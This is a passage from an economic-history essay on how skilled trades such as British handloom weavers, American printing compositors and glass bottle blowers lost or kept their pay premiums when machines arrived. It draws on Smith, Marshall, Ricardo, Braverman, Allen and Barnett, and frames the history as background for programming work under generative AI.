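# When skilled trades lost pay and status to new technology, and what that suggests for software work under AI

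## How skilled work earns a premium, and how the premium can disappear

Since the Industrial Revolution, several occupations that paid well for a hard-won skill have lost pay, jobs or standing after machines, software or cheaper producers abroad became able to do the work. The handloom weavers of early nineteenth-century Britain are the best-known example. Glass bottle blowers, printing compositors, machinists, toolmakers and translators later faced the same kind of change, with widely varying results. Programming is also skilled, well-paid work, and since 2022 a growing part of it has been taken over by generative AI, software that produces text and computer code on request.

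An occupation's pay premium is how much more its workers earn than the average worker, or than workers with similar schooling and experience. The two measures can differ. Surgeons earn far more than the average worker, but the gap is smaller when they are compared with other people who trained for a decade.

The lecture *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) opens by comparing two American occupations. The median crossing guard earned $36,370 a year and the median air traffic controller $137,380. Both jobs consist of preventing collisions, and a mistake in either can kill someone. The pay differs because of supply, not usefulness. Nearly any adult could start work as a crossing guard after brief instruction, while directing aircraft takes long training and a certificate. Air traffic controllers are scarce in the economist's sense, meaning that few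 people are able and allowed to do the task relative to the demand for it.

### Where a premium comes from

The most obvious reason skilled workers are scarce is that training is expensive. Adam Smith, in *On Wages and Profit in the different Employments of Labour and Stock*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), listed the difficulty and expense of learning a trade among five circumstances that make pay differ between occupations. (Others on the list, such as unpleasant or irregular work, raise pay for reasons unrelated to skill.) Training, like an expensive machine, has to earn back what it cost. People are unlikely to give up years of earnings for an apprenticeship unless they expect later wages to make up for them, and if the trade stops paying enough, fewer young people enter it until the shortage pushes pay back up.

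Someone who has already trained can still lose a premium of this kind, even though it only covers the cost of training. A craftsman of forty cannot get back the years he spent as an apprentice. If his pay sinks towards a labourer's, he may well stay in the trade, because labouring is his next best job.

A skill can also stop being scarce without a new machine. The English economist Alfred Marshall gave the example of copying clerks in his textbook *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890. Copying documents by hand had once earned more than almost any kind of manual labour. Marshall expected it to rank among the unskilled trades as soon as nearly everyone could write. The work was as useful as before and no easier to do, but schools had produced more people who could do it.

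Talent here means ability that others cannot easily acquire by training and that a person can carry into other work. The market limits what even a great talent can earn. Marshall mentioned a singer, Mrs Billington, who was said to have made £10,000 in a single season at the start of the nineteenth century. He doubted that later singers would earn much more, since a human voice could reach only a limited number of people at once.

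Broadcasting removed that limit. *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (American Economic Association, 2023) summarises a study in which the economist Felix Koenig measured part of the result by comparing American towns that got a local television station in the 1940s and 1950s with towns that did not. Where a station opened, the share of entertainers who ranked among the top 1 percent of US earners doubled, while the number of entertainment jobs fell by roughly 13 percent. Towns where the authorities had delayed a planned station showed no such change, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to existing local booms. Presumably the performers were no more gifted than the year before, but television gave the best of them a larger audience and reduced demand for the others.

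Skilled work can command high pay when few people can do it. Talent is one reason for that scarcity, along with long apprenticeships and licences. Talent earns a premium only if it is rare and someone will pay for it. The source of the scarcity starts to matter when the market for a task collapses, because a talented person can use the ability in other work, while someone whose pay depended on a licence or on knowing one particular process has much less to transfer.

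An entry barrier is anything that limits who may do the work, such as an apprenticeship, a licence or a union rule. In practice, skill and entry barriers are hard to separate. An apprenticeship, for example, teaches the trade and also caps the number of people in it. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) treats expertise itself as both a source of higher pay and a barrier to entry.

How far a protected group of workers can raise its pay depends on its role in making the final product. Marshall worked this out for plasterers, whose labour is in demand because people want houses. If plasterers strike or are too few, their wages can rise a long way, provided that builders have no good substitute and buyers will pay more for a house rather than go without. Plastering's small share of the cost also helps, since even a 50 percent rise in plasterers' wages would hardly change the price of a house.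 Plasterers can gain still more if bricklayers have no other work to go to and accept lower pay, which leaves more money for plasterers. Substitutes limit these gains. Builders can use less plaster or bring in outsiders who do the job tolerably well, and a new machine or a foreign supplier can limit a group's pay in the same way.

A premium can also come from a temporary shortage. Marshall observed that new industries need people of unusual ability at first because nobody has done the work before, and that wages fall once the methods are familiar. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds the first half of this pattern in American data, where new kinds of work create new fields of expertise, and that expertise commands a premium. Workers in such an occupation will find it very hard to tell whether a shortage will last ten years or a whole career.

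### Rent

Economists use "rent" to mean pay above the amount that would keep a worker from taking the next best job. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) trace rents to bargaining, licensing and other regulation, social norms, and "efficiency wages", which employers set above the going rate so that people work harder or stay longer. They exclude the high pay of workers with specialised skills. The broader definition in the first sentence includes some of that pay when the skill is worth less in any other job, as it was for the craftsman of forty.

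Rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere, gives employers an extra reason to automate. Suppose a worker could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, and a union contract sets the wage at $27. An employer would save $3 an hour by buying a machine that does the same work for $24, but would have kept the worker at a wage of $20. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that, other things equal, automation falls most heavily on high-rent jobs. They estimate from US data for 1980 to 2016 that automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than those workers could earn elsewhere.

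Nobody observes rent directly, so the 35 percent is estimated from pay gaps between industries and occupations among similar workers, pay lost after layoffs, and how seldom people quit. The estimate describes broad groups of workers, not any particular trade. The model also holds each rent fixed, whereas a real union that saw the $24 machine coming might accept $23 and keep the jobs.

### Deskilling

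Every skilled occupation mixes expert tasks, which only people with its special training can do, with tasks that almost anyone could do. Deskilling changes how work is done so that less trained people can do it, with or without new equipment. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early calculating engines, explained in 1832 why employers benefit from it. A craftsman who makes a whole pin must have enough skill for the hardest step, and the employer pays for that skill during the easy steps as well. If the employer divides the work, he can pay skilled wages for the hardest step alone and lower wages for the rest. By Babbage's figures for English pin-making, using only fully skilled craftsmen would have more than doubled the labour cost, even if they had worked at the same speed.

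Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) built a general theory on this principle. In a craft, the worker holds the knowledge and decides how to do the job. Employers gain if they can collect that knowledge, move the planning into an office and leave workers to carry out instructions, because labour then becomes cheaper and easier to control. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. His main example was Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". Taylor spent twenty-six years on metal-cutting experiments and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job. His machinists then worked from instructions instead of their own judgement. Braverman expected the same to happen to office and technical work, since employers can subdivide mental labour too.

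The book became the founding text of labour process theory, a school in the study of work, according to the retrospective *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital*. Readers have often reduced it to the claim that capitalism makes all work steadily simpler. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman thought this too simple. His account leaves room for a small group whose knowledge becomes more valuable as everyone else's loses value.

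Braverman's principle is most useful for explaining what employers want. They may not get it, since a machine may take over the easy tasks and leave the expert ones to workers. The principle also doesn't explain what happens when the product gets cheaper and people buy more of it. Offshoring, which means moving work to producers in another country or buying the product from them, raises the same question. It adds competitors without changing the task, and its effect on pay depends on how much more customers will buy at the lower price.

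### A worked example

A little algebra makes the point precise. Suppose that labour is the only cost and that producers compete, so that the price of the product is w·a, where w is the wage per hour and a is the hours of labour in one unit. Customers buy A·(w·a)^(−e) units. Here A stands for the size of the market and e is the elasticity of demand: the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Multiplying the units sold by the labour in each gives the demand for labour:

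L = A·a^(1−e)·w^(−e)

Now fix the number of workers, as a strict apprenticeship rule might, and solve for the wage:

w = (A/L)^(1/e)·a^((1−e)/e)

When a machine halves a, the labor needed per unit, the same workers make twice as much, and the price has to fall until customers buy it all. If e, the price elasticity of demand, is 2, a 29 percent drop in price is enough to double sales. Each worker then sells twice the output at 71 percent of the old price and earns 41 percent more. If e is 0.5, the price has to fall by 75 percent, and the wage halves.

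If the machine also makes the work easier, so that twice as many people can do it, output is four times what it was.

| What the machine does | Elasticity | Output | Price | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves labour per unit | 2 | 2 times | down 29% | up 41% |
| Halves labour per unit | 0.5 | 2 times | down 75% | down 50% |
| Also doubles the number of able workers | 2 | 4 times | down 50% | unchanged |
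| Also doubles the number of able workers | 0.5 | 4 times | down 94% | down to one eighth |

So the same machine can raise a skilled worker's wage by two fifths or cut it by seven eighths, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls and whether the machine lets new people enter the trade.

Marshall's plasterers gained most from restricting their numbers when demand for houses was inelastic, and the formula gives the same result. If a trade halves its membership, its wage quadruples when the elasticity e is 0.5 but rises by only 41 percent when e is 2. A labour-saving machine also does the most damage when e is 0.5, so a trade that has gained a lot by keeping people out can also lose a lot when a machine lets others do its work.

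The formula can also be read with the wage held fixed, which suits an occupation that people enter and leave freely. Pay then stays near what they could earn elsewhere, and the number of jobs does the adjusting. When the machine halves a, jobs double if e is 2 and fall by 29 percent if e is 0.5. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives this rule, with an elasticity of one as the dividing line, and applies it to three American industries. His estimates, which he calls very rough, show demand growing far less responsive over time:

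| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that people put cloth to its most valuable uses first. While cloth is expensive, many wants go unmet, so each fall in price brings in new buyers and new uses. Once people have all the clothes and curtains they want, lower prices barely increase sales. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more people. In the later twentieth century, further productivity gains came with heavy job losses. An industry's past response to automation is therefore weak evidence of its next response unless we know how much unmet demand is left.

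The example leaves out the cost of the machine, so the price will fall by less than the saving in labour, and the machine's owner may keep part of the gain. New tasks can also appear, such as setting up and repairing the equipment, and these may require new expertise that earns its own premium. Most importantly, the example ignores that workers can change jobs. A wage of one eighth would not last long in most places, because people would leave for their next best job and few would replace them. The loss would then appear as fewer jobs. How quickly that happens depends heavily on the incumbents, the people already in the occupation when the technology arrives. They usually find it harder to leave than young people find it to choose a different occupation.

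### Pay, jobs and status

The same technology can lower wages in one trade and reduce employment in another, so it helps to consider the two separately. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their employment grew by 175 percent. Autor and Thompson argue that the results differed because software removed the simpler part of the accounting clerk's job and the harder part of the inventory clerk's.

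An occupation's pay should also be compared with other workers' pay. In a growing economy, it can rise every year and still fall relative to pay in other occupations, as Marshall thought was happening to many trained occupations of his time. Changes in an occupation's pay can differ from changes in workers' pay, because people move between occupations. Marshall showed with a small example that wages in every grade of work can fall by 10 percent while the average worker's wage rises by more than 25 percent, if enough workers move up to better grades. Conversely, an occupation can grow by attracting newcomers while its experienced workers leave or earn less.

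Status is harder to measure than pay. It covers autonomy (how far workers choose their own methods), control over who learns the trade and how, and social standing. In the traditional crafts that Braverman describes, workers used their judgment and learned through apprenticeships of three to seven years. Higher pay often came with higher social standing. Marshall wrote that observers in the early nineteenth century noticed a "social gulf" between English artisans and labourers as the artisans' wages rose to about double those of ordinary labour.

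Pay can also rise while workers lose autonomy. Braverman quotes Taylor's own story of a Bethlehem Steel labourer he called Schmidt, who agreed to lift, walk and rest only when a supervisor told him to. Schmidt loaded 47½ tons of iron a day, compared with the gang's earlier average of 12½, and his daily pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. Schmidt had no craft to lose, but skilled workers have taken similar bargains, and a wage series alone would show only the higher pay. Braverman adds that employers generally cut such bonuses once the faster pace had become normal.

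### The choice of cases

Seven cases follow, from the handloom weavers to programmers before generative AI. They cover manual and mental work, trades with strong unions and trades with none, and competition from foreign producers as well as from machines. In each case, an identifiable change affected a recognised skill, and historians or statisticians left enough evidence to trace the results.

Most of these occupations are well known because their members lost pay or status, so anyone who reads only about them will overestimate how often skilled trades lose. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and attributes the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation. Others disappeared because few people still wanted the service (boardinghouse keepers) or because a different technology made it obsolete (telegraph operators). But an occupation can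 survive and still lose its premium. Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018 and found that wages tended to fall where an occupation lost its expert tasks and to rise where it lost its simpler ones.

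## Handloom weavers in Britain, 1780 to 1840

To make cotton cloth, spinners twist raw cotton into yarn and weavers interlace the yarn on a loom. Inventors mechanised spinning about a generation before weaving, and for a while this made weavers much better off. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours by hand in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's spinning mule around 1780, and about 300 hours with power-assisted mules by 1795. It also reports that cotton grew from about 1 percent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent in 1811–13.

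Weavers still had to turn all this yarn into cloth by hand, at home or in small workshops. William Radcliffe, a cotton manufacturer, described in a memoir excerpted in the Modern History Sourcebook how people cut windows into barns and cart-houses and filled the buildings with looms. When the old buildings ran out, they built new cottages with loom-shops attached. Farmers had to raise wages to keep their labourers, according to William Cunningham's history *The Industrial Revolution*. The number of cotton handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 164,000 in 1801.

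Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, compares the earnings of weavers and building labourers. The two groups earned about the same in 1768. Weavers of coarse cloth did well around 1780, but by the end of the 1780s their pay had fallen back to roughly a labourer's. Weavers' pay rose sharply in the late 1790s, and for about twenty years they earned more than labourers, at the best times two or three times as much. Historians call this the golden age of the handloom weaver, which Acemoglu and Johnson date to about 1780 to 1800 and Allen to about 1793 to 1814.

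### How skilled was the work?

Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in one passage, but say in another that the trade was easily learned and generally needed no great skill. Both descriptions can be right, because "weaving" covered very different jobs. A weaver of plain calico repeated the same few movements all day. Children did this work too, although a child usually produced less than half as much as a man. Weaving patterned cloth, known as fancy weaving, needed a more complicated loom and more knowledge to set it up, and it was harder to mechanise. Cunningham reports in *The Industrial Revolution* that as late as 1840 people doubted that a machine would ever weave fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion.

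For plain weavers, the golden age was mostly a temporary shortage of weavers. Allen calls their extra pay a rent on a skill that had become scarce. It was scarce because the supply of yarn had grown faster than the number of weavers, but little kept it scarce, since a newcomer needed only a loom, a room and a little practice.

### The fall in pay

The statistician George Wood compiled the standard wage figures in 1910. They are in old pence, with 240 to the pound. Acemoglu and Johnson present them alongside estimates of the number of weavers and power looms.

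| Year | Handloom weavers' weekly pay | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Power-loom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240d. | 184,000 | few | few |
| 1813 | – | 212,000 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| 1820 | 99d. | 240,000 | 14,150 | 11,000 |
| 1830–31 | 75d. | 240,000 | – | 56,000 |
| 1833 | – | 213,000 | at least 100,000 | 75,000 |

Cotton factory workers, most of them spinners, earned about 120 pence a week from 1806 to 1820. Handloom weavers therefore went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less. By 1820 weavers also earned far less than unskilled men outside the industry. A builder's helper earned about 30 pence a day in the 1810s, so a weaver's 99 pence a week was little more than three days' pay for him.

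Consumer prices were about 10 percent higher in the early 1820s than at the start of the century, so falling prices do not explain the drop in weavers' pay. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833. Loom repairs, rent and similar costs fell only from 5¼ to 4¼ shillings, leaving almost 47 shillings for everything else in 1814 and less than 8 in 1833.

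These figures are uncertain. Merchants paid weavers by the piece, so historians know the rates better than they know weekly earnings, which depended on how much each person wove. Weavers probably produced more as rates fell, by working longer hours, in which case their earnings fell less than rates did, though nobody knows by how much. Brown (1990), in *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living*, uses an estimate of rising output per weaver but notes that Richard Needham, a weaver, told Parliament in 1833 that there had been no such gain in cambric since 1800. Many witnesses were petitioning for help and had a reason to exaggerate, although observers with no sympathy for them described the same poverty. Wood's table lists exactly 240,000 weavers for every year it covers from 1820 to 1831, which looks more like an estimate carried forward than a count.

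Allen checks the earnings with a different method. He takes the price of a standard cloth, subtracts the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's costs, and multiplies the remainder by the number of pieces a good weaver could finish in a week. He finds the same rise and collapse, but later. In his estimates, weavers earn more than labourers until about 1817, and their earnings collapse in the 1820s. Part of the difference from Wood's estimates may arise because Allen follows a good male weaver working full time, while Wood estimated an average. The size of the fall seems secure, but its timing is less certain, which matters a great deal for deciding what caused it.

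### Was it the power loom?

By Wood's figures, handloom weavers' pay fell by 165 pence between 1806 and 1830. It had already fallen by 141 pence by 1820, when handloom weavers still outnumbered power looms by about seventeen to one. These figures fit poorly with the usual account, in which the power loom ruined the weavers. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, a recent example of that account, says that handloom wages plummeted after the advent of power looms and that displaced weavers had nowhere to go.

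Power looms could have replaced only a small share of handloom weavers in 1813, even allowing for their higher output. The historian David Landes estimated that by the mid-1820s a power loom could do up to 7½ times the work of a handloom. If the much cruder looms of 1813 had already been that good, 2,400 of them would have replaced only 18,000 of the 212,000 weavers. Yet pay was already falling. Acemoglu and Johnson's average for the whole cotton industry in 1815 implies that handloom weavers then earned roughly 165 pence, almost a third less than in 1806.

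The years from 1815 to 1820 are harder to judge. On Allen's figures, the power looms of that time worked at about the speed of a good hand weaver, but for longer hours. If each did the work of two weavers, together they did the work of about 28,000 people, or 12 percent of the trade. Landes's ratio would make the share far larger, but it describes the improved looms of a few years later. In Bolton, the piece rate for weaving muslin, a finer cloth, fell clearly after 1800, while power looms could weave only coarse and, later, medium cloth. These looms therefore cannot have replaced muslin weavers, though they may have pushed some calico weavers into competing with them.

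Easy entry into the trade explains more of the early fall in weavers' pay than falling demand for their work does. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of handloom weavers grew by 30 percent while their pay fell by 59 percent. If employers had simply needed fewer weavers, the trade should have shrunk. Lower pay also did little to create more work, even if demand for cloth was elastic. In Allen's reconstruction, yarn made up about two thirds of the price of cloth, so a 10 percent cut in weavers' pay could reduce the price by only about 3 percent.

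The end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 made things worse. The economist David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* explained that men who leave the army and navy after a war compete for work and drive wages down. The Colne family's earnings fell by a third between 1814 and 1815. Other workers recovered from the slump. Coal hewers in Northumberland lost about a quarter of their daily pay between 1813–14 and 1819, but by 1825 they were earning more than before the fall. The Colne weavers, however, earned less in 1825 than in 1819.

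Weavers could do little to resist. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned collective bargaining, while factory owners informally agreed not to hire workers who had left another local employer. Weavers still struck in 1808 and 1818 and petitioned for a legal minimum wage, according to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*. Parliament rejected one minimum wage proposal after another, according to The New York Review of Books.

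Acemoglu and Johnson consider workers' lack of bargaining rights and the vote a critical reason they gained so little in these years. For the weavers, this looks like a secondary cause. Factory workers lived under the same ban on unions, and their money wages held steady. Weavers' pay also kept falling after Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824. Even a legal union would have struggled to organise some 200,000 people working in their own homes, in a trade that almost anyone could join.

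The power loom did its greatest damage later. Richard Roberts patented important improvements to it in 1822, and mills installed the new looms fastest in 1824 and 1825. In April 1826, during a severe slump, weavers in east Lancashire spent four days smashing power looms, but took care not to hurt people or damage other property. By then they earned 5 to 8 shillings a week when they could find work, down from as much as 23 shillings at the start of the century. The power loom prevented wages from recovering and then eliminated most of the jobs. The number of handloom weavers fell well after their pay had collapsed, from 240,000 in 1831 to 135,000 in 1839 and 40,000 in 1850.

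### How high pay helped to create the machine

Allen argues that the golden age also made the power loom possible. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented a loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 without producing a profitable machine. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803. It was slower than a good hand weaver, whose shuttle crossed the cloth 65 times a minute, compared with about 35 for the loom after allowing for stoppages. Horrocks's loom was still profitable because mills ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, hired women at lower wages to mind it, and stiffened the yarn beforehand with a new machine, which let one weaver with an assistant run two looms.

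The power loom also paid because handwoven cloth was expensive. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, a piece of cloth would have cost 249 pence instead of 279, and a power loom would have needed about 64 crossings a minute to be worth installing. On his account, inventors did not reach that speed until 1822. Without the high wages of the golden age, someone would have had to fund years of further development with no income from the machine, and Allen thinks that development might never have happened.

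The linen industry in Ulster provides some evidence that low wages delayed the adoption of power looms. The cotton power loom could weave linen after minor changes, but Ulster manufacturers still used handlooms in the 1840s, when a weaver cost about a shilling a day. They began to switch in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made labour scarcer and wages had risen.

Rent gives employers a reason to automate, as the previous section explained, and low pay weakens that reason. If early power looms could compete only with well-paid weavers, they could not have pushed weavers' pay below a labourer's wage before about 1822. By Wood's figures, weavers' pay was already well below that level. Low pay then kept some handlooms in use. Cunningham notes in *The Industrial Revolution* that hand weavers of some low-grade goods earned so little that machinery did not pay. Handlooms therefore survived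 longest in fancy cloth, which power looms could not weave, and in some of the cheapest work, where power looms saved too little money.

Mill owners also cared about reliability. A merchant who sent yarn out to cottages could not predict to within two or three weeks when all the cloth would come back. *The Industrial Revolution* adds that a power-loom manufacturer could fill an order promptly, though power-woven cloth sometimes cost slightly more.

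### Why weavers stayed

Many people stayed in handloom weaving although it paid less each year, and most of them had few other jobs open to them. Cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, while the number of handloom weavers rose by 56,000. The mills preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control, so a man of forty had little chance of getting work at a power loom. Farm work was probably hard to return to as well, since enclosure had reduced the common land. Landes thought that weavers were too stubborn to give up their independence for the discipline of better-paid factory work, which was probably true of some of them.

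A family would also gain less by moving than factory wages suggested, because part of the higher pay only made up for the high rents and poor sanitation of the towns. Brown studied earnings in 1835 and found that power-loom weavers needed substantially higher pay to accept these conditions.

Weavers had much to lose besides money. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) distinguishes people's standard of life, measured in wages and food, from their way of life, which historians cannot measure. In the golden age a weaver might choose which four days of the week to work. The whole family talked and sang as they worked around the loom, and ate when they liked. Weavers sold cloth rather than their time, and Thompson wrote that a man who entered the mill fell in status from someone "self-motivated", however poor, to "a servant or a 'hand'". He also notes that a weaver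 and his wife on the edge of starvation still ranked themselves above a domestic servant.

Thompson is persuasive on why people resisted the factory, but weavers who worked at home were losing their freedom too. By the 1830s, they were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. They could choose when to start, but the low piece rate left them little choice about when to stop. They kept a sense of their own standing long after they had lost the pay that once supported it.

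Historians disagree about how the trade ended. Thompson believed that the weavers died out, some early because of poverty, while young people stopped taking up the loom. Others have disputed his dates and his explanation, and few researchers have searched local records for evidence of early deaths. When Brown counted handloom weavers together with factory workers, he found no improvement in cotton workers' living standards until the 1840s, by which time most of the handloom weavers had gone.

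### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". Two years later he withdrew that view in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles*. He wrote that workers' belief that machines often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

He argues from a worked example. A capitalist who produces food and other necessities has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000. He keeps £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 to pay wages again. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 profit and is as rich as before, but he has only £5,500 left for wages. As long as the machine keeps earning him £2,000 a year, he has no reason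 to mind that he now employs less than half as many people.

Ricardo added several qualifications. He had assumed a sudden invention, but real machines spread gradually and are mostly paid for out of new savings. Cheaper goods would help capitalists save more and, in time, hire more workers. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain. Almost two centuries before Allen made a similar argument, Ricardo wrote that machinery and labour are in constant competition, and that often the machine cannot be used until wages rise.

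The documents suggest that Ricardo changed his mind about machinery more through reading and discussion than because of the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably persuaded him, which is plausible because he entered Parliament in 1819, when their protests were at a peak, and sat on a committee that heard about the poverty of labouring families. But Piero Sraffa shows in his *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* that Ricardo was still defending his old view in 1820, after the worst of those protests. When an article published that January argued that machines reduce wages, Ricardo wrote to its author that they never reduce the demand for labour. He began to waver that autumn while writing notes on a book by Thomas Malthus, which discussed an argument against machinery by the economist John Barton. One of Ricardo's dinner guests also recorded that his own objection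 had set Ricardo thinking. Ricardo had apparently not changed his mind by late November 1820, but by March 1821 Malthus knew that he had.

Ricardo's chapter never discusses the handloom weavers, and its example does not fit them well. In the example, workers suffer because total output falls and their employer has less to spend on wages. The cotton industry, by contrast, produced more cloth every decade, and it employed more handloom weavers in 1820 than in 1806, at less than half the pay.

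## Glass bottle blowers and printing compositors, 1885 to 1986

Unlike the handloom weavers, American bottle blowers and printing compositors had strong national unions and long apprenticeships. Both crafts were well paid when inventors mechanised their work, within about twenty years of each other. Most bottle blowers lost their trade, while most compositors kept theirs and gained a shorter working day.

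Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, followed both crafts through union records, wage agreements and manufacturers' figures. He asked how much of the difference between the crafts came from the unions' actions, and concluded that the unions had less influence than their leaders believed.

### The two crafts

A compositor set type for printing, using a method that had hardly changed in four hundred years. He picked metal letters one at a time out of a divided case, lined them up in a small tray, and adjusted the spaces until each line was the right width. After the printing he put every letter back in its compartment. He also had to decipher handwriting and know spelling, punctuation and where to divide a word.

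A bottle blower worked in a team, called a shop, of three skilled men and four boys. He gathered a lump of molten glass on the end of a pipe, rolled it, blew it partly into shape and lowered it into an iron mould, which a boy closed around it. Then he blew until the glass filled the mould. Another boy carried the bottle to the finisher, the third skilled man, who shaped the neck and lip with hand tools.

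Bottle blowers earned more than compositors. They averaged about $7 a day in 1905, three to four times a labourer's wage, while a New York compositor made about $4 a day in 1891. Wheeler (1911), in *The Passing of the Glass Blower*, called the bottle blower the "aristocrat" of the labour world, with high wages, short hours and working rules that his union drew up and enforced.

### The Linotype

The *New York Tribune* began using the first commercial Linotype in July 1886, according to cultureNOW's *Linotype Machine Invented*. The operator typed at a keyboard, and each key released a small brass mould of a letter. When the line was full, the machine cast it as a single piece of lead. The printer melted the lines down afterwards, so nobody had to sort the letters.

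Printers measured their output in ems, an em being a square as wide as the type is high. A hand compositor set at most about 1,000 ems an hour, and a Linotype operator set 4,000 to 6,000. By January 1904 about 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada, and Barnett estimated that they did the work of 36,000 hand compositors. He started with four men to a machine, or 30,000, raised this to 45,000 because many offices ran two or three shifts, and then lowered it to 36,000 because operators worked about eight hours a day where hand compositors had worked ten. The United States had only a little over 100,000 printers and compositors in 1900, so about a third of the trade was at risk.

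Far fewer printers lost their work. In fifteen New York offices surveyed in 1895, 293 Linotypes had displaced 544 of 1,512 printers, fewer than two for each machine. Publishers had put their own compositors at the keyboards, and they set more type because typesetting was cheaper. They stopped buying ready-made "plate matter", which they had used because hand composition was expensive. Editors discarded finished copy more freely, and rival newspapers competed by adding pages. Barnett judged that, from about 1897, the growth in demand more than made up for the labour the machines saved.

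Compositors were lucky that demand grew through thicker newspapers, which gave them more pages to set. If publishers had instead cut their prices and sold more copies of the same paper, the extra work would have gone to the men who ran the presses, since a compositor sets a page once however many copies the press prints.

The first few years were still hard. Linotypes spread fastest from 1894 to 1896, in the middle of a depression. Most of the men who lost their jobs were older compositors who had spent their careers setting plain text and could not work the keyboard fast enough. Some moved to small towns that the machine had not reached, some formed partnerships that sold typesetting below their own union's scale, and some left printing.

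The compositors who stayed did well. In New York, the union rate for hand composition in 1891 came to about $4 for ten hours, while the minimum for a Linotype operator in 1904 was $4 for eight hours. Barnett estimated that hourly pay rose about 20 percent across the ten largest American cities, and many operators earned more than the union minimum, which few hand compositors had done. Work also became steadier, and the "tramp printers" who had traveled from town to town looking for a few days' work almost disappeared. But operators everywhere agreed that setting type at machine speed was far more exhausting than setting it by hand.

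### Union power and printers' skill

The International Typographical Union decided early to seek control of typesetting machines rather than oppose them. In 1888, when North America had fewer than a hundred, the union's convention urged local unions to recognise the machines and get members the jobs of running them. An 1889 rule reserved those jobs for trained printers. The union kept even its own apprentices off the machines almost entirely until 1903, because apprentices learned faster than the displaced men and would have taken their places. Local unions accepted lower pay, set by "learners' scales", while a man was in training, and several bought or rented machines for members to practise on.

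Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the union with the outcome. So did the economist John Commons, who wrote in 1906 that the Linotype had made it possible to replace a boy's three-year apprenticeship with three months' training for a girl, and that the union had prevented this.

Barnett thought they had cause and effect reversed. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Non-union offices, which could hire anyone, nearly always hired printers, and employers in other countries did the same. The union's share of male operators also rose from 92 percent in 1901 to about 94 percent in 1904. If a union rule had been forcing employers to waste money, it would probably have worked best at the start and then weakened. Barnett's explanation was that operating the Linotype required almost everything a compositor knew except the layout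 of the type case, and required him to apply it faster. The machine cost as much to house and maintain when it ran slowly as when it ran quickly, so a slow operator was expensive even at a low wage.

The non-union offices are his best evidence, because union rules cannot explain whom they hired. But thousands of printers were looking for work in the 1890s, and an employer who could hire a trained man had little reason to find out what a typist might do after a year's practice. Women held about 15 percent of all jobs as printers and compositors in 1900 and only about 5 percent of the machine jobs in 1904. The union probably had the most influence over who learned the machines first, and on what terms. Even the eight-hour day took little force to win, because publishers needed their largest staff in the last hours before going to press, and cheap machine composition let them employ more people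 for a shorter day.

Barnett first published this part of his study in 1904 and changed little for the book, so it covers only the Linotype's first seventeen years. Doughtery's *The Evolution of the Printing Industry* (1916) gives a gloomier account of what followed. Newer Linotypes could switch quickly between typefaces and were beginning to take display work from compositors who had thought their work was safe. Specialist typesetting shops were also competing fiercely on price and working their operators hard. Doughtery was writing for the newspaper of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical rival of the craft unions, so he had reason to think that a craft union's success would not last.

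### The Owens machine

The first bottle-making machines, like the Linotype, needed skilled operators. From 1898 glassworks used semi-automatic machines to make jars and other wide-mouthed containers. Two operators could make 4,300 quart jars a day, compared with 3,600 from three hand blowers.

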